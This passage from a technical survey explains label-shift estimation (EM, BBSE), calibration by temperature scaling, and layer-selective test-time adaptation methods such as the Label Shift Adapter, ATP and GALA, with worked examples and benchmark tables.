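For example, suppose a calibrated two-class classifier always gives the first class a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2. The classes are equally common in the source domain, and the classifier labels 80% of each class correctly. If the first class makes up only 10% of target inputs, the classifier gives it a probability of 0.8 on $0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.2=26\%$ of them. The average predicted probability, 0.356, is the first estimate of the class's frequency. Correcting the predictions with that estimate and averaging again gives 0.269. Repeating this gives 0.217, and the estimates converge to the true value of 0.1.

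These steps maximise the likelihood of the target inputs. Up to a constant, its logarithm is

$$\sum_k\log\sum_y\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,p(y\mid x_k).$$

Alexandari and colleagues proved that this function is concave in $q$, so EM can't get stuck at a worse local maximum. EM also needs no retraining and has no adaptation rate to tune.

### Estimating them from the confusion matrix

Lipton and colleagues proposed Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), which uses the classifier's known error pattern instead of its probabilities. On held-out labelled source data, the developer measures how often the classifier predicts class $i$ when the true class is $j$. These rates form the confusion matrix $C$. Under label shift they stay the same in the target domain, so the frequencies of the predicted classes there, $\mu$, satisfy

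$$\mu=C\,q, \qquad q=C^{-1}\mu.$$

In the example, the classifier predicts the first class for 26% of target inputs. It makes this prediction for 80% of inputs in that class and 20% of the others, so $0.26=0.8q+0.2(1-q)$, which gives $q=0.1$ without any iteration. The same reasoning gives a test for label shift, because if $C$ is invertible, the predicted frequencies change only when the true ones do.

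BBSE works with biased or uncalibrated classifiers, but it needs source examples of every target class and an invertible $C$. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) notes that even an invertible matrix can amplify small errors. An error of one percentage point in $\mu$ becomes an error of 1.7 points in $q$ with the 80% classifier, and 10 points with a classifier that is right 55% of the time. Sampling error can also make some estimates negative, in which case BBSE needs a further step, such as setting them to zero.

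### How the estimates fail

EM is much more sensitive to poor calibration. Suppose the classifier in the example makes the same decisions but reports 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. BBSE still returns 10%, but EM returns 23%. If the classifier is underconfident and reports 0.7 and 0.3, EM's estimate falls to zero. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, analysed a two-class case like this one. If a classifier reports confidence $c$ but is right with probability $r$, EM's estimate of the first class's frequency is too high by

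$$\frac{(1-2q)(c-r)}{2c-1},$$

provided the result lies between 0 and 1. The error is therefore worst when a large label shift meets a badly calibrated model.

Even with a classifier calibrated on the source domain, both methods can fail if the features have shifted too. Suppose the two classes remain equally common, but a noisy camera makes the classifier miss half of the first class instead of a fifth. It now predicts that class for only 35% of inputs, and both EM and BBSE estimate the class's frequency as 25%. The log-frequency correction would then make the classifier even less likely to predict the class it is already missing.

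### Temperature scaling

The usual repair for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{a_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{a_k/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and one below 1 concentrates them. Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class never changes. In the earlier example, tripling the logits 2, 1 and 0 raised the top probability from 67% to 95%, and a temperature of 3 would bring it back to 67%. The developer normally chooses $T$ to minimise cross-entropy on held-out labelled source examples.

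A temperature can't correct label shift. A two-class prediction of 0.6 stays above 0.5 at any temperature, but the right answer in the first example was 0.143. The log-frequency correction can't replace a temperature either. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) notes that correcting only the biases is not enough when the original probabilities are miscalibrated. A model often needs both, with the temperature applied first, because dividing by $T$ afterwards would also shrink the frequency correction.

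Alexandari and colleagues found that temperature scaling alone often left a network systematically biased towards some classes, which can appear as label shift in EM's estimates. They therefore added a bias term for each class, fitted on the same held-out source data. They also estimated the source class frequencies by averaging the model's calibrated predictions instead of counting labels, so that with enough data EM estimates no shift when there is none.

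The table gives the median squared error in the estimated ratios $q(y)/p(y)$ under the most severe random label shifts tested, with 8,000 target images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100. BBSE here uses the model's predicted probabilities instead of its predicted classes.

| Calibration on source data | CIFAR-10, EM | CIFAR-10, BBSE | CIFAR-100, EM | CIFAR-100, BBSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0080 | 0.0009 | 1.72 | 0.44 |
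| Temperature | 0.0069 | 0.0009 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Temperature and class biases | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

EM clearly outperforms BBSE when the classifier is calibrated with a temperature and class biases, although a regularised version of BBSE did slightly better than EM on CIFAR-100 when the shift was mild. EM is far worse than BBSE without calibration. Garg and colleagues attribute EM's advantage to the detail in the calibrated probabilities, much of which BBSE loses by reducing the classifier's behaviour to a confusion matrix.

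Better estimates also improved accuracy. On photographs of the retina, Alexandari and colleagues reduced the share of healthy patients from 73% to 50%. EM raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points without calibration, 2.7 with temperature scaling, and 4.6 with both temperature scaling and class biases.

### When features and class frequencies both shift

These results come from pure label shift, which is rare outside simulations. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) varied the class frequencies in 14 image, text and tabular datasets whose features also differ between domains. Tent and recomputing batch statistics often helped when the class frequencies stayed the same, but tended to do worse than no adaptation under severe label shift.

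Two corrections reversed this. The first resampled the target data so that each predicted class appeared equally often during adaptation. The second estimated the true class frequencies and reweighted the final predictions. Together they often improved the adaptation methods' accuracy by 2 to 10 points under large label shifts, and changed it by less than half a point when there was no shift. Reweighting alone could slightly lower Tent's accuracy when the label shift was small.

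On images, the frequency estimates were also more accurate when they came from an adapted classifier. This favors adjusting the features first, but skewed classes can spoil that adjustment, so neither problem is easy to solve first.

### The Label Shift Adapter

Park, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts*, tackle both at once. Their adapter is a small network that takes an estimate of the class frequencies and changes the end of the classifier to suit them. If $h$ is the feature vector and $W$ and $b$ are the last layer's weights and biases, the new logits are

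$$(\gamma_h h+\beta_h)(W+\Delta W)+(b+\Delta b).$$

The adapter produces the scale $\gamma_h$, the shift $\beta_h$ and the changes $\Delta W$ and $\Delta b$, so it can do more than the log-frequency correction, which changes only $b$. It increases the number of parameters in a small image network by about 1%.

Park and colleagues start with a classifier trained on source data in which some classes are much more common than others. They freeze it and train only the adapter, on the same labelled data. At each step they give the adapter one of three sets of frequencies: the source frequencies $\pi_s$, equal frequencies, or the source frequencies in reverse order, so that the rarest class becomes the commonest. The loss is the cross-entropy of

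$$\mathrm{softmax}(a+\tau\log\pi_s),$$

where $a$ is the vector of adapted logits and $\tau$ is 0, 1 or 2 respectively.

The added term simulates a change in class frequencies without resampling the data. With $\tau=0$, this is ordinary training. With $\tau=1$, the loss includes the source frequencies, so the adapter learns logits that leave them out, as if all classes were equally common. With $\tau=2$, the logits have to cancel the source frequencies a second time, which favours the rare classes. In practice, the adapter receives a single number for how far the frequencies lean towards the common source classes, which Park and colleagues found made training more stable.

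At test time, the estimated class frequencies start out equal and move slightly towards the average prediction for each new batch. Those predictions come from the adapted classifier, so the procedure resembles EM spread over many batches. Meanwhile, an entropy-minimisation step adjusts the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers, as in Tent.

The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. In the source data, the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. In the skewed target sets the ratio was 50, and the classes were ranked by frequency either in the same order as in the source or in reverse. IABN is a normalisation layer designed to handle batches dominated by a few classes.

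| Method | Same order | Balanced | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.8 | 44.7 | 33.9 |
| Tent | 80.4 | 43.7 | 20.3 |
| Tent with adapter | 80.4 | 53.9 | 30.3 |
| IABN | 76.2 | 62.2 | 49.7 |
| IABN with entropy step and log-frequency correction | 78.9 | 58.9 | 39.7 |
| IABN with entropy step and adapter | 80.6 | 63.3 | 71.6 |

The adapter raises Tent's accuracy by ten points when the order is reversed, but the result is still less accurate than the unadapted model. It works much better with IABN, which suggests that the output layer can't make up for badly skewed batch statistics. The simple log-frequency correction does poorly in the same test, perhaps because corrupted images make both the probabilities and the estimated frequencies unreliable. Giving the adapter the true frequencies raises accuracy on the reversed set only from 71.6% to 72.9%, so its own estimate is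 good enough there. On the balanced set, the true frequencies add six points.

The largest gain was on VisDA-C, where the classifier is trained on rendered 3D models and tested on real photographs, with the class frequencies reversed. Tent scored 48.7%, below the unadapted model's 51.5%, and adding the adapter raised Tent's score to 73.0%. On part of DomainNet, where the class frequencies differ naturally, the average gain over Tent was only 1.3 points.

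Training the adapter resembles meta-training because it simulates shifts on labelled source data, but it has no inner loop. The adapter receives the simulated class frequencies rather than estimates from a batch, and its loss doesn't measure the effect of an entropy step. A meta-gradient version would draw a skewed, corrupted batch, estimate its class frequencies, take the entropy step, and then train the adapter by backpropagating a labelled loss through all these steps.

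### Does calibration survive without target labels?

Under pure label shift, a developer can check or refit a temperature without target labels, because labelled source examples weighted by $q(y)/p(y)$ behave like labelled target examples. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) develops an estimator for this case. When the features shift, a developer can no longer use source labels to estimate how often the model is right in the target domain, and recent evidence on calibration without target labels is much less encouraging.

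The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that temperature scaling and similar methods reduced this error for recent image models on ordinary data and mild corruptions, but could increase it under severe shifts. This can happen, for instance, if a model is underconfident on source images. The fitted temperature is then below 1, which raises the model's confidence and can leave it overconfident when accuracy falls.

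Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared calibration methods on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including changes of medical scanner. For single models, the most consistent method was temperature scaling with a few unrelated texture images added to the labelled source data. About one texture for every ten source images worked well. However, adding the textures often made calibration worse on the source domain and tended to hurt ensembles.

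Such a temperature is fixed before deployment. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a frozen model on 15 corruptions in turn. Its calibration error was about 20% on both the first and the last 1,000 images, but the relation between confidence and accuracy was very different between the two sets, so one temperature is unlikely to suit both. Entropy minimisation adds to the problem by making the model more confident as it adapts.

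Their alternative uses no temperature. It randomly perturbs the means and standard deviations of an image's early features, which mostly carry its style, and measures how often the predicted class stays the same. The confidence is that fraction, lowered when the model seems to have collapsed. On average, this reduced calibration error by 13 percentage points compared with conventional methods.

Other work also uses a temperature but fits it to a second set of predictions instead of labels. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) chooses a temperature for a general-purpose model such as CLIP by matching its predictions on the target data to those of another model. In *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare CLIP's predictions before and after adaptation. If adaptation has lowered the entropy of a prediction, they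 raise that image's temperature just enough to restore the original entropy, and they leave all other predictions unchanged.

Using a temperature to restore the original model's entropy gave the lowest average calibration error of the label-free and standard corrections tested, across five adaptation methods and 15 datasets on a version of CLIP with a base-size transformer. It also kept every gain in accuracy, because a temperature can't change the chosen class. But restoring the old entropy only helps if the original model's uncertainty was about right, and it removes any extra confidence justified by the adapted model's higher accuracy. Matching another model has a similar weakness, since the temperature will reproduce that model's calibration errors.

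### Output layers and meta-gradients

None of these methods trains its temperature or class biases through a test-time update. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes the closest methods, which use altered images or several known domains to train a network that predicts a suitable temperature for each input. Like the Label Shift Adapter, they learn from simulated shifts without an inner gradient step.

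Entropy would be a poor inner loss for adapting a temperature. Jiang and colleagues prove that entropy always rises with $T$, so a step that lowers entropy always lowers $T$, whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. An outer loop could learn to shrink or reverse that step, but the temperature would still move in the same direction in every domain. A meta-trained temperature therefore needs a different unlabelled loss, such as one based on agreement between altered versions of an image.

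Minimizing entropy can also fail when adapting class biases, because a large enough bias towards one class brings the entropy of every prediction close to zero. The likelihood that EM maximizes is a better objective. If the model is calibrated and the shift is a pure label shift, this likelihood is highest at the true class frequencies, so meta-training has little to improve. Meta-training would help more when the features also shift and the maximum moves away from those frequencies.

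ATP, a method by Bao and colleagues, adapts the output layer along with the rest of the network by entropy minimisation. It uses meta-gradients on labelled source data to learn how far each group of parameters should move, not to learn a temperature or a frequency correction.

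## Choosing which layers move and how far

The type of shift suggests whether to adapt the feature layers or the output layer, but a developer usually doesn't know the type, and the model may face both covariate and label shift. Most of the methods described so far always adapt the same parameters. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of parameters matters by adapting one part of a network at a time and freezing the others.

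### What each layer can repair

Lee and colleagues start with a network of two layers,

$$f(x)=v^\top\phi(Bx).$$

The matrix $B$ turns the input into features, $\phi$ replaces every negative feature with zero, and $v$ combines the features into a prediction. Suppose training has found values $B_S$ and $v_S$ that fit the source domain perfectly.

Their first proposition covers a change to the inputs. Each target input is $Ax$, a source input multiplied by an invertible matrix, and its correct output is the same as before. Changing the first layer to $B=B_SA^{-1}$ always repairs the damage, because

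$$v_S^\top\phi(B_SA^{-1}\,Ax)=v_S^\top\phi(B_Sx).$$

Changing only the last layer may not correct for the shift. If every feature is positive on source inputs and $A$ reverses the sign of the input, every feature becomes negative and $\phi$ sets it to zero. The network then outputs zero whatever $v$ is.

In the second proposition, the inputs stay the same, but each correct output is multiplied by a number $t$. Setting $v=t\,v_S$ fits the new outputs exactly. Changing only the first layer may fail, for example if $v_S$ has only positive entries and $t=-1$. The correct outputs are then negative, but a sum of nonnegative features with positive weights can't be negative.

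This second case changes the right answer for each input but not the class frequencies, so it isn't label shift. Label shift can be corrected by the log-frequency correction, which also needs only the last layer. Both propositions are about what a layer could do with the right parameters, but a gradient step on an unlabelled loss may not find those parameters.

The pattern also appears in larger networks, at least when labels are available. Lee and colleagues added noise to the weights in one part of a trained CIFAR-10 classifier, then fine-tuned one part on labelled images. When the noise was in the first block of layers, accuracy reached 92.5% after tuning that block, 87.8% after tuning the whole network, and only 33.7% after tuning the last layer. When the noise was in the last layer, tuning that layer gave 91.8% and tuning the first block gave 37.4%. Tuning the block just before the last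 layer worked as well as tuning the last layer, so the tuned part doesn't always have to be the one with the noise.

When target data is scarce, tuning the whole network can do worse than tuning one block, even though full tuning could make the same repair. Lee and colleagues prove, for a linear network, that full fine-tuning can change the last layer to fit a few new examples and thereby spoil predictions for familiar inputs missing from the sample. Tuning only the first layer avoids this and reaches zero error.

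### Freezing layers without labels

To test adaptation without labels, Lee and colleagues used MEMO, which adapts the model to one image at a time. It makes altered copies of the image (32 in these tests), averages the model's predictions for them, and takes one or two gradient steps to lower the entropy of that average. MEMO normally updates every parameter and resets the model after each image. Lee and colleagues also ran it online, without the reset.

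The table shows percentage accuracy at the worst severity, averaged over 10 corruptions for CIFAR-10-C and 14 for ImageNet-C. For CIFAR-10-C, "first block" also includes the layer before it.

| Adapted parameters | CIFAR-10-C, episodic | CIFAR-10-C, online | ImageNet-C, episodic | ImageNet-C, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| All | 71.7 | 69.7 | 47.8 | 1.8 |
| First layer | 69.0 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 46.4 |
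| First block | 69.0 | 75.3 | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| Last layer | 67.9 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |

On ImageNet-C, adapting all the parameters online ruined the model, while adapting only the first block gave the best online result. But when the model was reset after every image, adapting all the parameters worked best on both datasets. One plausible reason is that a single step on a few early parameters hardly changes the model. Over hundreds of images those steps add up to a useful correction, whereas the same number of steps on the whole network takes it far from its trained weights.

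The collapse to 1.8% probably makes adapting all layers look worse than it is. For ImageNet-C, Lee and colleagues reused the step size that MEMO's developers had recommended for the episodic version, so a smaller one might have prevented the collapse. The choice of layers is therefore hard to separate from the choice of step size. Adapting the first layer online also lowered accuracy on foggy images, from 55.2% to 46.5%.

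Lee and colleagues also tried freezing parts of Tent, but didn't get the results they expected and didn't pursue it. Their evidence for adapting early layers without labels therefore comes from one method and from image corruptions, which mostly affect the input.

A developer with labelled target images can choose which layers to adapt by trying each block. Lee and colleagues also tested an automatic rule, Auto-RGN, which sets the learning rate for each group of parameters according to the size of its gradient relative to the size of the parameters. On seven labelled tasks, it matched or beat full fine-tuning, though it was usually a little worse than trying every block. But at test time the gradient comes from an unlabelled loss, and a large gradient may only mean that changing those parameters is an easy way to make the predictions more confident.

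### ATP: one learned rate for each module

Bao and colleagues' method, ATP, learns which layers to move and how far from labelled source domains. They developed it for federated learning, in which many devices, called clients, train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. Each client's data has its own distribution. For example, one phone's owner may photograph mostly dogs, and another phone's camera may blur every picture. New clients join later with unlabelled photographs.

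ATP starts from a shared model that has already been trained, and never changes it. It divides the model into modules, which are slightly smaller than layers. A batch-normalisation layer, for example, has four: the stored mean, the stored variance, the scale and the shift. Each module $l$ has parameters $w_l$ and its own adaptation rate $\alpha_l$, and adapts by

$$w_l'=w_l+\alpha_l h_l.$$

For ordinary parameters, the direction $h_l$ is the negative gradient of the entropy, as in Tent. For a stored mean or variance, it is the value computed from the current batch minus the stored value. A rate of 0 keeps the source statistic, a rate of 1 replaces it with the batch statistic, and a rate in between mixes the two.

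All the rates start at zero. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The server sends the current rates to a random group of source clients.
2. Each client takes a batch of its images, ignores the labels, and adapts the shared model with those rates.
3. The client measures the adapted model's cross-entropy on the same batch, now with the labels, and changes the rates to lower it. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for its other batches, starting each time from the unadapted model.
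4. The server averages the rates from all the clients in the group.

A new client downloads the model and the final rates, then runs only the unlabelled half of step 2. Like ARM, ATP scores the model on the same batch it adapted to.

### Why ATP needs no second derivatives

The meta-gradient for a starting parameter contains a Hessian, because moving the starting point changes the unlabelled gradient there. ATP's starting point is fixed. The directions $h_l$ depend on the model and the batch but not on the rates, so $w_l'$ is a straight-line function of $\alpha_l$ with slope $h_l$. By the chain rule,

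$$\frac{\partial \ell(w')}{\partial\alpha_l}=h_l\cdot\nabla_{w_l}\ell(w').$$

A client computes one gradient from the entropy loss, which needs no labels, and another from the supervised loss, then takes their inner product separately for each module. A module's adaptation rate rises when this product is positive and falls, sometimes below zero, when it is negative. Bao and colleagues also divide each gradient by the square root of the number of parameters in the module, so that large modules don't dominate.

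The simplification depends on taking only one step. With two entropy steps at a shared rate $\alpha$, the second gradient $g_1$ is computed at a point that the first step has already moved, so

$$\frac{\partial w''}{\partial\alpha}=-g_0-g_1+\alpha H_1g_0,$$

where $g_0$ is the first gradient and $H_1$ is the Hessian of the entropy after the first step. The second derivative has returned.

ATP's online version avoids this while still using past batches. It computes every direction from the original model, averages the directions seen so far, and applies the average once:

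$$w_l^{(k)}=w_l+\alpha_l\,\frac1k\sum_{s=1}^{k}h_l^{(s)}.$$

After a thousand batches, the model is still only one step from its starting point, whereas an ordinary online method would have taken a thousand steps. Averaging over more batches makes the direction of that step less noisy. Taking only one step makes the kind of drift that ruined MEMO's results on ImageNet-C much less likely, but the average will respond slowly if the target domain changes again.

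### What the rates achieve

Bao and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 240 source clients and 60 target clients and simulated three kinds of shift. For feature shift, the source clients had 15 kinds of image corruption and the target clients had four others. For label shift, two classes made up 80% of each client's images, and those classes differed between clients. The hybrid shift combined both. The table shows percentage accuracy on the target clients, with batches of 20 images. The "best single block" method follows Lee and colleagues and uses labelled validation data to choose the block.

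| Method | Feature shift | Label shift | Hybrid shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 69.4 | 73.0 | 63.7 |
| New batch statistics | 73.5 | 54.5 | 50.4 |
| Tent | 71.8 | 50.1 | 46.1 |
| MEMO | 72.4 | 77.3 | 68.1 |
| EM, class frequencies | 65.2 | 80.7 | 69.9 |
| Best single block | 69.9 | 76.0 | 66.9 |
| ATP, each batch separately | 73.7 | 79.9 | 73.1 |
| ATP, online | 74.1 | 82.0 | 75.4 |

Tent gains two points under feature shift but loses 23 under label shift, where a batch's statistics mostly reflect its two common classes. EM does well under label shift but poorly under feature shift. ATP's online version beats the best specialized method for each pure shift by only 0.5 and 1.2 points, but it leads the next-best method by 5.5 points under the hybrid shift.

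ATP's whole gain of 11.7 points under the hybrid shift comes from adaptation, because its meta-training leaves the model unchanged and the first row of the table gives the model's accuracy without adaptation. Results for MT3, Meta-TTT and MABN are harder to interpret because meta-training also changed the model itself, so part of the improvement or loss was there before any test-time step.

The method also works for new visual domains. On PACS, Bao and colleagues learned the rates on three styles of picture and tested them on the fourth, with skewed class frequencies throughout. On art paintings, online ATP raised accuracy from 71.6% to 83.5%, while the best other method reached 74.6%. On cartoons it reached 79.5%, only slightly above EM's 78.9%. Rates learned for the shared CIFAR-10 model also still worked after the model had 100 more rounds of training, raising its accuracy under the hybrid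 shift by nine points or more.

Bao and colleagues found that accuracy under the hybrid shift rose by 4.4 points when ATP changed only the ordinary parameters, by 1.1 when it changed only the normalisation statistics, and by 9.4 when it changed both. The combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains, presumably because a better classifier helps more when the features are right, and vice versa.

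### Negative rates

Largely as one would expect, the rates ATP learns mainly move the earlier layers under feature shift, and they move the last layer under label shift. More surprisingly, the rates for the normalisation statistics are positive under feature shift but negative under label shift. A negative rate moves the stored mean away from the mean of the target batch, which makes the features even less like the source features.

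Bao and colleagues explain this with a one-feature example. The feature is normally distributed around −1 in one class and +1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in both. The classes are equally common in training, so the stored mean is 0. The classifier predicts the positive class whenever the normalised feature is above 0, so the stored mean is the decision boundary.

In the target domain, five sixths of the inputs are positive, so the mean rises to 2/3. With a rate of 1 the boundary rises to 2/3 too, and the classifier wrongly rejects a third of the positive inputs. But positive inputs have become more common, so the boundary should move down. By Bayes' rule, the best position is where

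$$\log 5+\frac{2x}{0.8^2}=0,$$

which gives $x\approx-0.51$. Moving the stored mean there takes a rate of about −0.77. Accuracy is 89.4% with a rate of 0, 71.5% with a rate of 1 and 93.0% with a rate of −0.77.

So a negative rate does roughly what the log-frequency correction does, but through a feature layer. The shift in the batch mean indicates which class has become more common, and the layer's boundary moves in that class's favour. This works only if a change in class frequencies caused the shift. If a new camera had raised every feature by 2/3, the boundary should have risen by the same amount, and the negative rate would have increased the mismatch from 0.67 to 1.18.

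### When the rates meet the wrong shift

ATP therefore has to learn its rates from the kind of shift expected at test time. Bao and colleagues tested this by learning the rates under one shift and using them under another. The table shows percentage accuracy for the version that adapts to each batch separately.

| Rates learned under | Tested on feature shift | Tested on label shift |
|---|---|---|
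| No adaptation | 69.4 | 73.0 |
| Feature shift | 73.7 | 65.1 |
| Label shift | 68.0 | 79.9 |
| Hybrid shift | 72.7 | 78.9 |

Rates learned under feature shift reduce accuracy under label shift to 65.1%, eight points lower than without adaptation. Using rates learned under label shift when the features shift lowers accuracy by 1.4 points. Rates learned under the hybrid shift are only one point less accurate under either shift than rates learned for that shift alone. A developer who is unsure which shift to expect would do well to include both kinds in the source domains, even though this slightly lowers accuracy if only one occurs.

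One fixed set of rates can work for both feature shift and label shift, which is somewhat surprising because feature shift needs positive rates on the statistics and label shift needs negative ones. The other modules can probably compensate for much of this difference. ATP cannot detect the type of shift at test time and switch between sets of rates.

### How many rates and how many source domains

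Learning anything from simulated adaptation raises the question of whether it will carry over to new domains. Bao and colleagues prove a bound on the gap. Let $\hat e(\alpha)$ be the average error after adaptation on the source clients and $e(\alpha)$ the expected error after adaptation on a new client. With $d$ rates, $N$ source clients and $K$ batches per client,

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_{\|\alpha\|\le R}|e(\alpha)-\hat e(\alpha)|\ge\epsilon\Big)\le\Big(\frac{12LHR}{\epsilon}\Big)^{d}\cdot4\exp\Big(-\frac{NK\epsilon^2}{2(\sqrt K+1)^2}\Big).$$

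Here $R$ limits the size of the rates, $L$ limits how quickly the model's output changes with its parameters, and $H$ limits the length of each module's direction $h_l$.

The first factor is the number of meaningfully different settings of the rates, and it grows exponentially with $d$. To keep the bound the same, the number of source clients has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of rates. This favors learning one rate per module over learning one per parameter.

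The number of batches per client matters much less than the number of clients. The fraction $K/(\sqrt K+1)^2$ is one quarter when each client has one batch and approaches 1 as $K$ grows, so unlimited data from the same clients helps no more than having four times as many clients with one batch each. More images from one camera provide little information about how cameras differ. Pooling all the clients into one source domain would greatly shrink the exponent. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, with 240 clients and two batches each, $NK/(\sqrt K+1)^2$ is about 82. Treating the same data as one client with 480 batches lowers it to 0.9.

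The bound is too loose to guarantee anything about that experiment. For a gap of ten percentage points, its last factor alone is about 2.6, and a probability can't exceed 1. The bound is better evidence about what helps than about how much data is enough. It also assumes that new clients come from the same population as the source clients, so it doesn't cover the failures in the transfer test.

### Updating the extractor and classifier together

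ATP was designed for models that are already trained. Nguyen, Qiao and Peng (2024), in *Adaptive Cascading Network for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, instead train the model so that one loss can safely update both the feature layers and the classifier. They were concerned with long online adaptation. In test-time training with a Y-shaped network, the second task changes the shared features but leaves the main classifier fixed, so the classifier may suit those features less and less as adaptation continues.

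In their network, the main classifier takes the features and passes its logits to a small auxiliary network, which outputs a second set of class probabilities. The unlabelled loss is the entropy of those probabilities. Its gradient must pass back through the main classifier to reach the features, so a single step changes both the classifier and the features.

During training, the inner step lowers this entropy on one half of a batch of altered source images. The outer step measures cross-entropy plus a multiple of the entropy on the other half. At test time the model updates its main classifier and its normalisation layers, including their statistics, and freezes everything else.

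Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, one after another, without resetting the model between them. With batches of 32, its average error was 23.0%, compared with 35.7% for Tent and 30.8% for new batch statistics alone. In a longer test, the corruptions slowly strengthened and weakened over a sequence of 135 domains. The method's error was 17.5%, compared with 64.3% for Tent. At the end of that sequence, Tent's accuracy over all the domains was 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

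To isolate the role of the outer loop, Nguyen and colleagues trained the same network on the sum of the two losses, without an inner step. They repeated the comparison with a network whose second task is rotation prediction. The table gives percentage error on CIFAR-10-C for different test batch sizes.

| Second loss and training | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, joint training | 27.9 | 47.2 | 66.5 | 75.9 |
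| Entropy, meta-training | 22.3 | 22.3 | 23.0 | 24.6 |
| Rotation, joint training | 28.2 | 27.0 | 28.8 | 27.2 |
| Rotation, meta-training | 24.0 | 24.4 | 27.9 | 28.2 |

Within a row the starting model is the same, so the rise from 27.9% to 75.9% must come from adaptation. Smaller batches mean noisier statistics and more steps over the same images, and the jointly trained model isn't robust to either. Meta-training removes almost all of this sensitivity. For rotation prediction, which was already stable, it improves results by about four points at the largest batch size and not at all at the smallest. Meta-training seems to matter most when adapting on the unlabelled loss can make the model much worse.

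The protection has limits. Nguyen and colleagues compared a model that had adapted to all the earlier corruptions with one that had adapted only to the current corruption. The two were about equally accurate on CIFAR-10-C, but on Tiny ImageNet-C the model that had adapted to more corruptions was 12 points less accurate, so its accumulated changes had hurt it. They also didn't vary the class frequencies. The method recomputes batch statistics, which ATP learned to move in the opposite direction under label shift, so the method's results on balanced data may not carry over to skewed data.

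### Selecting a layer by the consistency of its gradients

Unlike ATP and the cascading network, Gradient-Aligned Layer Adaptation (GALA) needs no labelled source data. *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation* (Sahoo, ElAraby and colleagues, 2024) introduces this method, which uses each new sample to update only the layer whose proposed step best aligns with its previous steps.

Let $u$ be the proposed step for a layer and $D$ the layer's total movement since a recent reference point. GALA computes the cosine of the angle between the step and the movement that would result from taking it:

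$$\cos\alpha=\frac{u\cdot(u+D)}{\|u\|\,\|u+D\|}.$$

The method updates the layer with the highest cosine if that cosine exceeds 0.75, and otherwise skips the sample. It moves the reference point to the current parameters every 20 samples so that a layer can change direction.

Suppose a layer has moved by $(3,0)$. A further step of $(1,0)$ has a cosine of 1, so GALA would accept it. A sideways step of $(0,1)$ has a cosine of 0.32 and a backward step of $(-1,0)$ has a cosine of −1, so GALA would reject both. But a backward step of $(-4,0)$ also has a cosine of 1, because it is large enough to reverse the total movement. The rule therefore gives little protection against a sudden large step, especially early on when $D$ is small. Sahoo and colleagues scale down the first few updates after each reset partly to limit such mistakes.

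GALA was tested with two existing losses, pseudo-labelling and SHOT. SHOT combines pseudo-labels with a reward for predictions that are individually confident but varied overall. The table gives mean percentage accuracy on four datasets of photographs and other pictures, including PACS. Auto-RGN is Lee and colleagues' rule, used here with gradients computed without labels.

| Adapted layers | ResNet-18, pseudo-labels | ResNet-18, SHOT | ResNet-50, pseudo-labels | ResNet-50, SHOT |
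|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 64.8 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| All | 60.8 | 61.6 | 63.9 | 63.0 |
| Auto-RGN | 64.0 | 63.6 | 68.9 | 66.3 |
| GALA | 66.5 | 66.4 | 69.8 | 69.2 |

Adapting every layer is worse than adapting none in all four columns, and GALA beats both. But it improves on the unadapted model by only one to two points, so GALA mostly prevents harm here. The differences were far larger on a continuous sequence of CIFAR-10-C corruptions. With SHOT, the error was 89.3% when all layers adapted, 43.5% with no adaptation, and 20.5% with GALA. Sahoo and colleagues report each method with the best settings from a sweep, which a developer without target labels might not find.

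They also compared GALA with the ideal choice of block on selected shifts where that choice matters a great deal. Always adapting the best block, which requires target labels to identify, gave 64.1% accuracy. GALA gave 59.4%, a random block 53.1%, and the worst block 43.5%. The best block depended on both the shift and the unlabelled loss, so no fixed rule such as "adapt the early layers for new visual domains" would have been right every time.

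ATP and GALA both measure agreement between gradients, but ATP compares the unlabelled gradient with a supervised gradient from the source domains, while GALA compares it with its own history. Steps that keep pointing the same way are less likely to be noise, but they can still be wrong. For example, a model that is gradually assigning every image to one class also receives very consistent gradients. GALA's threshold would not stop this collapse, although restricting each update to one layer should slow it down.

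### Learned optimisers and generated parameters

All of these methods move parameters along a given direction and differ in how they scale it. A learned optimiser replaces the scaling with a small network $u_\phi$, which receives the gradient, and often a record of earlier gradients, and outputs the update:

$$\theta'=\theta+u_\phi\big(\nabla L_u(\theta)\big).$$

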